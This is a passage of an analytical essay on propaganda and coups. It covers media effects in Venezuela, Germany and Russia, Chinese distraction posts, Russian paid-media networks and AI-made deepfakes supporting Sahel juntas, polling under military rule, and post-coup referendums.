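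The private channels' news blackout did not keep Carmona in power, and Chávez was back in the palace early on 14 April. Human Rights Watch describes how community radio stations broke the blackout and called his supporters into the streets. Venezuelans also had telephones and foreign news channels. The army mattered at least as much. Carmona's decree had alienated officers who accepted Chávez's removal but not the abolition of the legislature and the courts. Paratroopers at Maracay declared for Chávez, and the palace guard retook the building. The coup would probably have collapsed a little sooner if the private channels had reported all this.

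Some of Chávez's opponents do not accept that it was a coup. They argue that the high command was filling a power vacuum after the president ordered the use of force against protesters. In August 2002 the Supreme Court agreed and dismissed the charges against four senior officers, but it later annulled that ruling. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the episode fairly clearly qualifies as a coup attempt because soldiers held the president against his will. It counts as a failed attempt because he was back within three days.

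### Why a hill can serve as an experiment

Neither case shows how many people changed their views because of television. Asking viewers does not help much, because people choose what to watch. If viewers of an opposition channel vote against the government, the channel may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen it because they already disliked the government.

Researchers get around this by comparing places instead of viewers. Whether a town receives a channel depends on the transmitter's distance and power and on whether a hill stands in between. Engineers use a formula called the Irregular Terrain Model to predict the signal at any point on a map. Two similar towns at similar distances from a transmitter may get very different reception because one lies behind a ridge. The residents did not choose their reception, and there is no other obvious reason for the ridge to affect how they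 vote. If the towns' votes diverge after the broadcasts change, the broadcasts are the likely cause.

The comparison is misleading if reception is correlated with something else that affects votes. Broadcasters build transmitters near cities, and city people vote differently from villagers, so researchers have to adjust for population, income and past votes. They also run a placebo test, which checks whether reception seems to affect votes in years when it could not have done so. If it does, some other difference between places is affecting the results. Experiments on AI persuasion avoid this problem by assigning messages at random, which was not possible with Hitler's speeches.

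The size of the effect depends on how many people heard the message and how many already agreed with it. Economists therefore calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already convinced. Suppose a government gets 40 percent of the vote in towns without its channel and 43 percent in towns with it, where half of the voters watch. The three extra points came from that half, so the government gained six points among viewers. Since 40 percent of voters already supported the government, only 60 percent could be persuaded, and the persuasion rate is 6 divided by 60, or 10 percent.

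### Germany and Russia

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with different radio reception before and after the Nazis controlled broadcasting. From 1929 the democratic governments of the Weimar Republic broadcast political news favourable to themselves and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. The growth of the Nazi vote slowed in areas with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. By the election on 5 March, five weeks later, the effect had reversed, and areas with radio had moved towards the Nazis.

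The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent in March 1933. Radio explains only part of that rise. Storm troopers were also beating up opponents, and police arrested thousands of Communists after the Reichstag fire. But there is no obvious reason for terror to have been worse in places with better reception, so comparing places by reception helps separate the effect of radio from the effect of terror. The effect of radio also reversed when the stations changed hands, which is more convincing than a single difference would be. If areas with radio had simply been more hostile or friendlier to the Nazis, the effect should have kept the same sign.

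After the election, radio helped the party recruit members, and later it encouraged ordinary Germans to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. Nazi radio was most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and it had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been weak. A ruler who takes over a radio station can therefore expect it to do more to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents.

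*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studies the Russian parliamentary election of December 1999, when NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of Russians could receive it. NTV had taken over transmitters that Soviet planners had built for an educational channel, so its reach had little to do with politics in the 1990s.

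Access to NTV reduced the vote for Unity, the government party, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so part of the effect came from people staying at home. Unity won about 23 percent nationally, and would have won roughly 30 percent without NTV if the channel had the same effect everywhere it reached.

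This is a very large effect for a television channel, and Russia in 1999 was probably an unusually favourable place to find one. Unity was a few months old, so voters had few settled opinions about it, and parties in general were weak. NTV's owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, backed a rival party, so the study measures the effect of one partisan channel among several more than the effect of accurate news. Unity's patron, Vladimir Putin, became acting president two weeks after the vote. In April 2001, state-controlled Gazprom took over NTV.

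### The closure of RCTV

Chávez did something similar in Venezuela through licensing instead of a takeover. In late 2006 he announced that the government would not renew RCTV's 20-year broadcasting licence, and on 27 May 2007 a new state channel, TVES, replaced it on the same frequency. The government cited RCTV's part in the 2002 coup and alleged breaches of broadcasting law. But it renewed the licence of Venevisión, which Chávez had also accused of involvement in the coup and which had since stopped criticising him. Human Rights Watch concluded that the government had singled out RCTV for its politics.

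The closure is relevant here as the best-studied case of a government removing a critical broadcaster, but letting a licence expire is not a seizure of power. Chávez still faced competitive elections. In December 2007 he narrowly lost a referendum that would have abolished presidential term limits, then won a second referendum on term limits in 2009.

In *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, Knight and Tribin (2019) used the limited reach of Globovisión, the other opposition channel, which had only four transmitters, three around Caracas and one in Valencia. After the closure, people in those two areas could still watch opposition television without paying for cable, while people in the rest of the country could not.

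About 9 percent of households in the two areas watched RCTV's news before the closure, and almost nobody watched the replacement channel afterward. Households without cable lost 22 minutes of RCTV news a day and made up half of that by watching 11 more minutes of Globovisión. Knight and Tribin had found earlier that viewers of opposition channels also tuned out when Chávez's compulsory broadcasts interrupted the news.

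Chávez's vote then fell by about 5 points in places without Globovisión and by about 7 points in places with it. The 2-point difference is the estimated effect of keeping an opposition channel. Turnout rose by about 4 percent in places without the channel and 8 percent in places with it. Approval surveys show the same pattern, as does the protest data that Knight and Tribin (2022) added later. From these figures they calculate a persuasion rate of 20 percent, which means that losing opposition television won over one in five of the people who lost it and did not already support Chávez.

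The gap faded over the following years and was hard to detect in the approval surveys by 2011. Knight and Tribin explain this with a model in which censorship works mainly on viewers who do not notice it, and viewers slowly learn that the news is censored. Suppose half of all governments are bad, and a channel has a 50 percent chance of finding out which kind is in power. If the government suppresses every bad report, a viewer unaware of the censorship hears no news and still thinks the government is 50 percent likely to be bad. A viewer who knows about the censorship reasons that a bad government always produces silence, while a good one does so only half the time, so the chance that the government is bad is two in three.

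Another possible, simpler explanation is the spread of cable, which carried Globovisión everywhere. Subscriptions rose from 17 percent of households in 2004 to 40 percent in 2011, so places without the channel's broadcast signal were gaining access to it anyway. The timing evidence is also weaker for votes than for approval. When Knight and Tribin treated the closure as if it had happened in 2009, they found nearly the same result as for 2007.

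Kronick and Marshall (2024), in *Collateral Censorship*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. RCTV soon reappeared on cable, so they compared polling stations where most households had cable with those where most did not. Voters who lost RCTV turned against Chávez by three or four points more than those who kept it. Kronick and Marshall think voters were punishing him for taking away their programmes, since RCTV had made the country's favourite soap operas. Voters who lost the channel became more negative about Chávez but not about the economy or the state of democracy, and the backlash was strongest where people had watched RCTV most.

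The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Both find that, among people who lost RCTV, those who could switch to Globovisión turned against Chávez more than those who could not. So friendlier news helped him, but not enough to offset the anger over the closure, which 70 percent of Venezuelans had opposed.

Closing RCTV also changed the other channels, so it may not have been a blunder. Kronick and Marshall used language models to classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts from 2006 to 2009. After RCTV closed, its two main competitors, Televen and Venevisión, became more favourable to the government compared with Globovisión, and television news moved away from crime and domestic policy. Newspapers did not change in the same way, which suggests that the channels were responding to the loss of a rival more than to fear. Because Televen and Venevisión reached nearly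 everyone, comparing towns cannot show how many votes the government gained from the change in coverage.

Studies that compare areas with different reception cannot detect effects that broadcasts have on the whole country, because those effects cancel out in the comparison. The method also cannot detect an effect on a few hundred generals, judges and party leaders in the capital, and all these studies measure the effects of weeks or years of broadcasting before elections, so they provide little evidence about the night of a coup.

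### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

To judge propaganda by its persuasion rate is to assume that it is meant to change people's opinions. Much of it seems too crude to do that, which is puzzling if governments know what they are doing.

*Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), by the political scientist Haifeng Huang, argues that a government shows it has money, organisation and obedient officials by filling every channel with slogans and making students sit through ideology classes. People may laugh at the slogans and still conclude that resistance would be hopeless.

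The argument depends on a weak government losing more than it gains by copying the display. Suppose that deterring protest is worth 5 to any government, and that the display uses resources worth 3 for a strong government and 8 for a weak one, because a weak government has to bribe or threaten people who would obey a strong one. Only the strong government gains by staging the display, so citizens who see it can infer that the government is strong, regardless of the slogans' content. If the display used resources worth only 1 for either government, both would stage it and citizens would learn nothing from it.

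Huang tested this with a survey of Chinese university students. Students who knew the official messages better were not more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong enough to keep order and less willing to take part in dissent. The survey can't rule out that cautious students simply study the official line harder. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) reports Huang's experiments in which only some participants saw heavy-handed propaganda. It worsened their opinion of the government and made them less willing to protest. A new junta might accept being disliked in return for less protest in its first few weeks, though resentment would build up.

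Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts describe another method that does not rely on persuasion in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). They obtained leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the city of Ganzhou, containing more than 43,000 posts by the "fifty-cent party", commenters nicknamed for their supposed fee per post. The posts were meant to distract the public, not to argue with the government's critics as many people had believed. Nearly all the writers were government employees, and there was no sign that anyone was paid fifty cents a post.

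The posts hardly ever argued with anyone. Most cheered for China, its revolutionary heroes or its achievements, and they came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear unrest. King and colleagues concluded that the posts were meant to change the subject. Their earlier study had found that Chinese censors leave up much criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together to act, whether or not those posts are critical. Both findings make sense if the government worries less about what citizens think than about whether they can coordinate. Distraction would then work better than argument, because answering a critic draws attention to the criticism.

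King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. They extrapolated from one district, so the number could be well off, and the leaked archive they used may not represent more sensitive work done elsewhere. The study also measures what officials posted, not whether the posts stopped anyone from talking about a protest. In April 2002, Venezuela's private channels tried a cruder method, showing cartoons while Chávez's supporters gathered, but this didn't stop the gathering.

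## Paid media and AI-made hero worship under the Sahel's juntas

China's government can have its own employees post on its behalf. The juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, in the dry belt south of the Sahara called the Sahel, are much poorer, but they have had help from abroad and, more recently, have used generative AI. The ruling officers practise military populism, meaning they claim to embody the popular will against discredited politicians and foreign powers. Many people there seem to agree, and they had good reasons to be angry before any propaganda reached them, so it is hard to tell how much the paid articles and fake videos have added to the juntas' support.

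### Five coups in three years

Soldiers in Mali arrested President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020 after months of protests. Colonel Assimi Goïta, one of their leaders, removed the interim president in May 2021 and took the office himself. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew the elected president in January 2022, and Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Damiba on 30 September that year. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tiani, who commanded the presidential guard, detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023.

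The juntas expelled French troops and brought in Russian forces, first mercenaries from the Wagner Group and then its successor, the Africa Corps, which answers to Russia's defence ministry. In September 2023 the juntas formed the Alliance of Sahel States. They later left the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc that had imposed sanctions on Mali and Niger.

All three men were still in power in late 2026. They have put off elections and dissolved political parties, most recently in Burkina Faso in January 2026, according to International IDEA's *Engaging Sahelian transitions*. They have not kept their main promise, which was security. The number of internally displaced people in the region has risen from 1.2 million in 2020 to 2.6 million now, according to Inclusive Peace's *Sahel Military Rule 2025 Status Update* (2026). On 25 April 2026 jihadists and Tuareg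 separatists killed Mali's defence minister, Sadio Camara, and drove Malian and Russian forces out of the northern town of Kidal.

Tiani nearly lost power himself. On 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers held an air base in Niger's capital, Niamey, and tried to enter the presidential palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reported that state television went off the air for about an hour and that the presidential guard retook the base with Russian help. Tiani's government blamed France for the mutiny, an accusation French officials called "pure fiction", according to Premium Times' *Failed Coup* (2026).

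### Niger before and after the coup

*Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024), from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, follows Russian networks through Niger's 2023 coup and counts 19 Russian disinformation campaigns against Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2018. The centre belongs to the US Defense Department, which had about a thousand soldiers in Niger at the time of the coup, so it is not a neutral observer.

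After Traoré's coup in Burkina Faso, pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram suggested Niger as a future target. Networks linked to Wagner then tried twice to start rumours of a coup there, once in February 2023 while Bazoum was abroad. People who start such a rumour lose almost nothing if it fails. If it spreads, officers may start to wonder which of their colleagues would join a real coup, though the centre offers no evidence that Tiani's officers took any notice of the rumours.

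During the July coup, Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, welcomed it on Telegram. Networks linked to Wagner encouraged violence against pro-Bazoum demonstrators and spread so many false claims that fact-checkers struggled to keep up. One observer told the centre that "everything seems to be a lie or exaggerated". People who think this may stay at home even if they believe none of the claims.

In the following weeks the networks tried to derail talks between the junta and regional mediators. They claimed that ECOWAS was about to invade and that French fighter jets had started arriving in Senegal to help. ECOWAS had threatened to use force, so the invasion claim exaggerated a real threat. Content about Niger on 45 Russian state and Wagner Telegram channels rose by 6,645 percent in the month after the coup. But these channels had presumably said little about Niger before, and any outlet covers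 a country more after a coup. The increase is good evidence that Russia reacted quickly, but it isn't evidence of why the coup happened.

Microsoft's *Russia's influence networks in Sahel activated after coups* (2023) describes the protests in Niamey after the coup. The first opposed the coup, and the junta violently suppressed them. Thousands then rallied for the junta, some with Russian flags. Two local groups helped organise and promote these rallies. PARADE Niger seems to be a creation of Russia's foreign ministry, with little support of its own. The Union of Pan-African Patriots is a party built around a former legislator, Abdourahamane Oumarou, who urged his 179,000 Facebook followers to join the protests while he was in Russia for a summit. A page linked to him that normally advertised musicians was renamed Espoir 227 and began to praise the junta in the style of a news outlet, though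 Microsoft could not establish whether Oumarou directed it.

Microsoft's analysts would not treat the flags as a measure of support for Russia. Some protesters may have wanted a Russian alliance, some may have been joining the winning side to protect themselves, and pro-Russian groups may have paid others. For many, the flag had simply become a way to reject France.

The case of Maikoul Zodi is similarly hard to interpret. He coordinated the Niger branch of Tournons la Page, a network that campaigns for democratic changes of government. He condemned the coup two days after it happened, but about a week after the coup he appeared at a stadium rally for the junta. Peruchon and Layan (2026, *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs*) found the network named as a target in Russian files and think that Russian agents infiltrated it. Zodi denies any outside influence and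 says he changed his position because the ECOWAS sanctions were cutting off electricity, medicine and food. The Russian briefing note on his branch dates from August 2024, a year after the rally, so his explanation for the change seems at least as good as theirs.

### The Company's price list

Those files belonged to a Russian influence network that calls itself "the Company". Somebody sent 76 of its internal documents, totaling 1,431 pages, to the editor of The Continent, an African newspaper. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026), written for the investigative group Forbidden Stories, describes their contents. Prigozhin's associates built the network, and European security sources say that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was supervising it by the end of 2023, after his death. Journalists have not been able to document a financial link to the SVR because the Company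 handles part of its money in cash.

The Company had 98 operatives by May 2024, spread between St Petersburg, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. It spent about $7.3 million between January and October 2024 on work in some 30 countries. (Peruchon and Layan also give this figure in euros, but most of the sums in the files are in dollars.) That is about $730,000 a month, half what Montesinos paid each month to control Channel 4, Peru's most important broadcaster.

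The Company could afford to work in so many countries because it bought articles one at a time. Africa Confidential's *How Moscow wages social media war* (2026) reports that about 35 outlets published 700 stories for fees of $250 to $700. At those prices, the stories cost $175,000 to $490,000 in total, or 2 to 7 percent of the budget. They praised the Alliance of Sahel States and the juntas, and attacked sanctions and Western troops. One $500 article, placed in Burkina Faso, claimed that wreckage of a Ukrainian drone had been found at the site of an ambush that killed Wagner and Malian soldiers. Some publishers admitted taking money but said they had not known it came from the Russian state.

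The fees were large for the people who received them. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, earned more from three articles at $50 each than from his usual monthly salary. When his employers suspected him of being a mole, they threatened his life, and he fled the country by canoe. In Chad, police arrested four journalists for helping the Russians place articles. One of them, Olivier Monodji, spent four months in prison before a court dropped the charges. He said two men with press cards had introduced themselves as Belarusian reporters who wanted to train local journalists.

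Some of the Company's plans went beyond placing articles. A strategy paper, apparently from August 2023, included a scenario for a military takeover in Senegal. The SVR would support the local armed forces with official Russian troops, and the Company would then suppress or encourage protests, depending on the version of the plan. No coup took place, and an opposition candidate won Senegal's presidential election in March 2024.

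In Bolivia the Company worked for a sitting president, Luis Arce. In June 2024 a general sent troops and armoured vehicles to the presidential palace in La Paz, and Arce's opponents accused him of staging the coup attempt to win sympathy, which he denied. The Company sent specialists to La Paz and tried to draw public attention away from the accusation. An internal biography credits one of the Company's managers with the strategy for limiting the damage.

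The Company's staff were writing for the people who paid them, and they exaggerated. Peruchon and Layan found that they claimed other organisations' achievements and left out their own failures. In September 2024, for example, the Russian House in Bamako, Mali's capital, paid the airfares of young delegates from neighbouring countries to a conference there. At the closing ceremony, the Malian organisers asked them to sign statements supporting their countries' entry into the Alliance of Sahel States. A Senegalese delegate refused because his government knew nothing about it. The Company still listed its work on the conference as an achievement, though Senegal, Guinea and Chad have not joined the alliance.

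Africa Confidential's *Propaganda swamps social media but Moscow fails to sway the juntas* (2026) checks the Company's claims more systematically. Its staff claimed a decisive role in creating the Alliance of Sahel States, but Africa Confidential's analysts say the three juntas formed it themselves in response to ECOWAS pressure. The staff also claimed to have written Mali's 2023 mining code, but it was largely the work of a Malian expert, Mamou Touré, and did not favour Russian companies. They took credit for Niger's decision to cancel a French uranium licence, but Bazoum had been considering that before the coup. Like the CIA officers who wanted more money for El Mercurio, the staff had a reason to claim results.

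France has run a covert network in the region too. In December 2020 Facebook removed about a hundred fake accounts, pages and groups that it linked to people associated with the French military. The accounts posed as locals in several African countries, mainly the Central African Republic and Mali, defended French policy and criticised Russia. Facebook removed two Russian networks the same day. The French and Russian accounts had argued online and accused each other of being fake. The episode makes the juntas' claims about French plots easier to believe, though it does not prove them.

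### What 30,558 posts can show

*Mapping Digital Influence, Political Legitimacy, and Geopolitical Realignment in West Africa* is the largest recent attempt to measure the juntas' online support. CDD-West Africa, a research and advocacy organisation, produced it with an Ivorian human rights group and funding from Canada's foreign ministry. The researchers searched news sites and public posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and Telegram from July to September 2025, using English and French keywords about coups, sanctions, sovereignty, Russia and France. After removing irrelevant material, they had 30,558 publications. They compared daily volumes with political events, mapped which sites shared which stories, and read the most popular posts closely.

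They sorted some of this material into themes:

- 2,255 posts concerned ECOWAS, mostly portraying it as a tool of France that punishes soldiers but tolerates civilian presidents who rewrite constitutions.
- 927 posts concerned the Alliance of Sahel States, which they presented as an established power with mass support.
- About a thousand posts concerned Russia or Wagner. The researchers give the number as both 982 and 1,019.
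- 104 posts were explicitly anti-French, though hostility to France ran through the other themes as well.

These groups make up at most 14 percent of the collection. Posts about the alliance peaked at around 50 a day in September 2025, after the three states announced they were leaving the International Criminal Court. That is a small number for three countries, although a few posts reached very large audiences. TikTok carried 30 percent of the posts about the alliance and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the likes, comments and shares. Only 2 percent of the posts about Russia were on TikTok, and most were web articles. So the material that excited young people was mostly about the alliance, and Russia played little visible part in it.

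CDD-West Africa concludes that much of this activity was coordinated. The best evidence is an article about Goïta's visit to Moscow, which several Facebook pages posted in nearly identical words within minutes of each other. But people often share news articles word for word, and the researchers concede that surges after political events may be spontaneous. A keyword search also can't separate propaganda from reporting. The BBC and RFI appear in the network map of the alliance theme, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the "American" posts in the anti-French group were news agency reports. One of the most popular videos in the collection, with over 130,000 likes, counts as alliance material because its maker added the hashtag, though it showed an activist denouncing the president of Côte d'Ivoire.

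The study's biggest gap is WhatsApp, which the researchers call the most widely used platform in the Sahel but could not include because its messages are private. They also left out material in local languages. Only about 35 percent of adults in Burkina Faso could read in 2022, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Burkina Faso*, so a voice message in Mooré, the country's most widely spoken language, could matter more than any article in the collection. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to what educated, urban and foreign audiences saw, but not to what most people in the Sahel heard.

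### The AI-made Traoré

In early 2023, a few months after Traoré's coup, videos circulated in Burkina Faso of self-described pan-Africanists urging the country to back the junta. The speakers, an early example of synthetic supporters, were avatars from Synthesia, a commercial service that companies mostly use for training videos. They spoke stiffly, and journalists soon recognised their faces from the company's catalogue. Nobody has publicly established who ordered the videos.

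By 2025 the fakes were much better and imitated celebrities. AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025) describes a song in which the American singer R. Kelly, who is serving a 30-year prison sentence in the United States, appears to praise Traoré as a man whom bullets can't bring down. The song had over two million views within about two months. Other videos used Beyoncé, Justin Bieber and Pope Leo XIV. The videos began spreading around the time that the head of US forces in Africa set off protests by accusing Traoré of spending the country's gold on his own protection.

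Two anonymous sources who spoke to AFP disagreed about who was responsible. A Burkinabè communications specialist said some videos came from people who wanted advertising money and others from a junta unit, the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, run by an activist in the United States. The specialist ruled out direct Russian control but said Russia amplified the material. An American researcher pointed to reports of Russian links, especially in campaigns aimed at Ghana and Nigeria. All these groups were probably involved to some extent, since anyone who posted a popular Traoré video could earn something from it.

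Many viewers must have known that Kelly had not recorded the song. The song could still help Traoré, because a Ghanaian who sees its two million views may conclude that he has many admirers. The junta has also made false claims about its record. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that the junta used footage of cheap housing in Algeria and presented the housing as its own work.

Traoré's image draws on Thomas Sankara, who ruled from 1983 until soldiers killed him in a coup in 1987. Sankara gave Burkina Faso its name and wore a red beret with military fatigues. In *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré*, Olaigbe (2026) describes how Traoré deliberately echoes Sankara, and argues that the image has almost nothing to do with Traoré's record, which includes a suspended constitution and accusations of crimes against humanity. That seems a little too strong. The image is false on security,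 but Sankara's admirers wanted independence from France, and Traoré expelled French special forces in 2023 and broke off diplomatic relations in June 2026.

Correcting it from inside the country is dangerous. AFP reports that the authorities treat sharing or commenting on posts about jihadist attacks as glorifying terrorism, which carries one to five years in prison, and that they have sent some journalists to the front line.

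Other parties to the Sahel's wars also use AI-made propaganda. The Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, studied it in *Algorithms at War*, which allAfrica summarises in *AI Deepfakes and Fake Fighters Reshape Mali's Information War* (2026). Jihadists linked to al-Qaeda have made only AI-generated posters so far. Supporters of the Tuareg separatists invented "Azzghim", a realistic fighter who can denounce the Africa Corps without risking death because he doesn't exist. The Africa Corps and Mali's government use AI far more systematically, and some of the material has drawn nearly five million views. After the defeat at Kidal, the Africa Corps used deepfakes to make its defeat look less severe and to claim that France and Ukraine had equipped the attackers.

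The institute's director, Bakary Sambe, also cites 19 Russian campaigns in the region since 2018. This is the Africa Center's 2024 figure, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute also repeats, so the three organisations count as one source for it.

Disinformation also targets the juntas. On 1 March 2026, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a fake clip of Burkina Faso's state news showed a presenter announcing that Traoré would send two infantry battalions to Tehran. The accounts Scoop Africa and La Dépêche africaine posted it at 1:04 and 1:08 a.m. One post passed 500,000 views, although the broadcaster quickly disowned the clip. RFI's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States* traces at least ten such campaigns to the same group of accounts, including a false report that Burkina Faso had agreed to test a Russian vaccine. Most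 of the Facebook pages were located in Côte d'Ivoire, a frequent target of the juntas' supporters, but nobody knows who runs them. All three juntas have banned RFI, a French public broadcaster, so its report on fakes aimed at them is fairly credible. The researcher Philip Brant told RFI that invented massacres make people doubt reports of real ones, which helps the juntas in the end.

### Did the campaigns cause the coups?

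The Africa Center says Russian networks "helped prime and promote" the coups in all three countries. Microsoft thinks the coups had local causes and that Russia's campaigns acted afterwards as an "accelerant". It adds that backing a coup carries little risk for Moscow. If the coup fails, Russia has annoyed a government that was already unfriendly, and if it succeeds, Russia is the new rulers' first friend. Both describe years of pro-Russian content before the coups, so they mainly disagree about whether that content made any officer more likely to act.

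The Africa Center's view has some support. The campaigns started in 2018, before all five coups, and the rumours about Niger and the scenario for Senegal show that people in these networks wanted coups and thought about how to cause them. But the motives of the actual plotters fit Microsoft's account better. According to Africa Confidential, Tiani and his colleagues acted because Bazoum had promised to allow prosecutions for corruption under the previous president. The day after they detained Bazoum, Niger's army command said it would back them to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. Singh would predict the army command's decision even if nobody involved had read a Telegram channel.

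Comparing countries also gives the Africa Center's case little support. The Center counts 80 Russian campaigns in more than 22 countries, most of which have not had a coup since. It also finds more disinformation in countries at war, which could mean that disinformation causes instability or that Russia targets unstable countries. Gabon had a coup in August 2023 without Russian flags. In Chad, the Company backed a president who was certain to win anyway, and one of its political operators was detained there.

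Propaganda most plausibly affected the outcome in Burkina Faso's second coup. While Traoré and Damiba were still struggling for power, Traoré's side said on state television that Damiba had taken refuge at a French base and was preparing a counter-attack. France and Damiba both denied it. Crowds attacked the French embassy, and Damiba resigned within a day. After years of hostile messages about France, many people were ready to believe the claim, and defending Damiba would have looked like defending France. But Burkinabè officers made the claim, and the hostility had older causes than Russian propaganda.

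French troops spent nine years in Mali while the violence spread. Niger and its neighbours still use a currency that France helped design and still guarantees, and companies from richer countries own many of the region's most valuable mines. A study summarised in allAfrica's *Coups in Africa* found that disappointment with elected governments gave officers some popular support before they seized power. In Mali, the disappointment came partly from an election that many people thought was unfair. The juntas in Burkina Faso and Niger mainly blamed their predecessors for losing ground to jihadists.

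The campaigns could more plausibly have helped the juntas after they took power, by drowning out critics and discouraging talks. Economists measured the persuasive effect of NTV and RCTV, but nobody has done so for these campaigns. Neither the Africa Center nor CDD-West Africa compares people who saw the material with similar people who did not. The campaigns did not give Moscow control over the juntas. In March 2026 the United States lifted sanctions on three senior Malian officers, and in November Goïta received the commander of US forces in Africa, according to aBamako's *le général d'armée Assimi Goïta reçoit le haut commandement militaire américain* (2026).

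### Polls under a junta

In its 2021–23 round, the research network Afrobarometer surveyed people in 39 African countries and found that 28 percent approved of the army governing their country. The figure was 76 percent in Mali and 70 percent in Burkina Faso, according to Africa in Fact's *Familiary breeds acceptance*. Africa Confidential reports that opposition to military rule had fallen by 40 points in Mali and 36 in Burkina Faso.

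Mattes, Peeraullee and Visser (2026), in *Democracy*, report the latest survey results from 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. Sixty-five percent of respondents reject military rule, down 11 points from a decade earlier. Those they call "committed democrats", who prefer democracy and also reject military, one-party and one-person rule, make up 36 percent of respondents overall, 64 percent in Zambia and 8 percent in Mali. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) argue that people across the continent want generals to remove bad leaders and then return to barracks, so approving of a coup does not mean approving of indefinite rule by the officers who carried it out.

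Africa in Fact's *Citizen perspectives on security, the state and military rule* notes that interviewers visited Niger before its coup and Mali after its two, and were working in Burkina Faso when its second coup took place. So 70 percent of Burkinabè accepted army rule in 2022, before the avatar videos and long before the fake R. Kelly. Traoré's AI-made image can't have created that support, although it may have helped him keep it as the war got worse.

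Goïta's government seems to have won over many Malians. *Most Malian Youth See Their Country As Headed in the Right Direction* (Adou, 2026) reports that 75 percent of Malians aged 18 to 35 think the country is going the right way, up from 14 percent in 2020. Seventy-one percent approve of the government's efforts to reduce crime.

There are several reasons not to take such answers at face value. Respondents who suspect that the interviewer works for the government may hide their views, and this preference falsification would inflate measured support for the juntas. Others may answer honestly but rely on news that the junta controls. Interviewers also can't easily reach villages that jihadists control, where people probably have the lowest opinion of the government's record on security.

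But fear can't explain everything, because the same young Malians complain about other things. Only 44 percent approve of the government's record on job creation, and 62 percent call the economy bad. If most of them were too frightened to criticise the government, we would expect them to answer those questions favourably too. But criticising the job market is safer than criticising the army, so this only partly settles the matter.

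A list experiment would be a better test. Interviewers read half of the respondents a list of three public figures and ask only how many of them they support. The other half hear the same list with the ruler's name added. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.8, about 60 percent of people support the ruler, and no one has had to reveal their own view of him. When Timothy Frye and colleagues tried this in Russia in 2015, they estimated Putin's support at around 80 percent, within ten points of ordinary polls. A similar result in Bamako or Ouagadougou would be strong evidence that most of the juntas' support is sincere, though it would not show how much of that support was won by deception.

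Even an accurate public poll would leave out the people most able to remove a junta. The soldiers who attacked Tiani's palace in August 2026 were a small fraction of the population, and he survived because the presidential guard and the Russians fought for him.

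## Votes held to ratify a seizure

In June 2023, Mali's junta held a referendum on a new constitution and announced that 97 percent of voters had approved it. People who take power by force often hold such votes and almost always win them. Since everyone expects them to win, it isn't obvious what they gain.

Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, point out that coup leaders have to justify both why they should rule and how they came to power. A vote can seem to justify both. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, France's elected president, could not legally stand for a second consecutive term, so he seized power on 2 December 1851. Less than three weeks later he held a plebiscite, a yes-or-no vote on a ruler or proposal. After winning it, he declared that more than seven million votes had "absolved" him.

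### What each audience gets from a vote

A vote held after a seizure of power gives foreign governments a reason to resume normal relations. For example, the American law that threatened Egypt's aid lets payments resume once a democratically elected government takes office, even if the new president is the officer who led the coup.

A vote to ratify a seizure gives officials a constitution to obey. Courts in Guinea and Gabon confirmed the election of coup leaders in 2025 and early 2026. Asiedu notes in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* that the judges considered only whether each vote followed the legal procedure, which the winner's government had written. Asiedu thinks they had little choice, because a ruler who controls the army can replace judges who refuse.

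People judge from the announced result what everyone else wants. Someone who voted no and hears that 98 percent voted yes may conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them. Even people who suspect fraud can't tell how much there was, so they don't know how many others would join a protest.

*From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (2019) argues that coup plotters use election results to judge whether they can remove a leader without provoking unrest. In Gabon, officers overthrew Ali Bongo in August 2023 within an hour of the announcement that he had won re-election. *Autocratic Elections* contrasts Mexico, where the 1982 election helped the ruling party entrench itself, with Guatemala, where fraud allegations that year led to protests and then a coup. A general who won a ratifying vote with 55 percent could be in more danger than one who never held a vote, which may be why the official figures are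 so high.

### How organisers secure the result

Organisers can control the question, the candidates, the campaign and the count. If they control the first three tightly enough, they may not need to falsify the count, and observers who watch only the polling stations will find little wrong.

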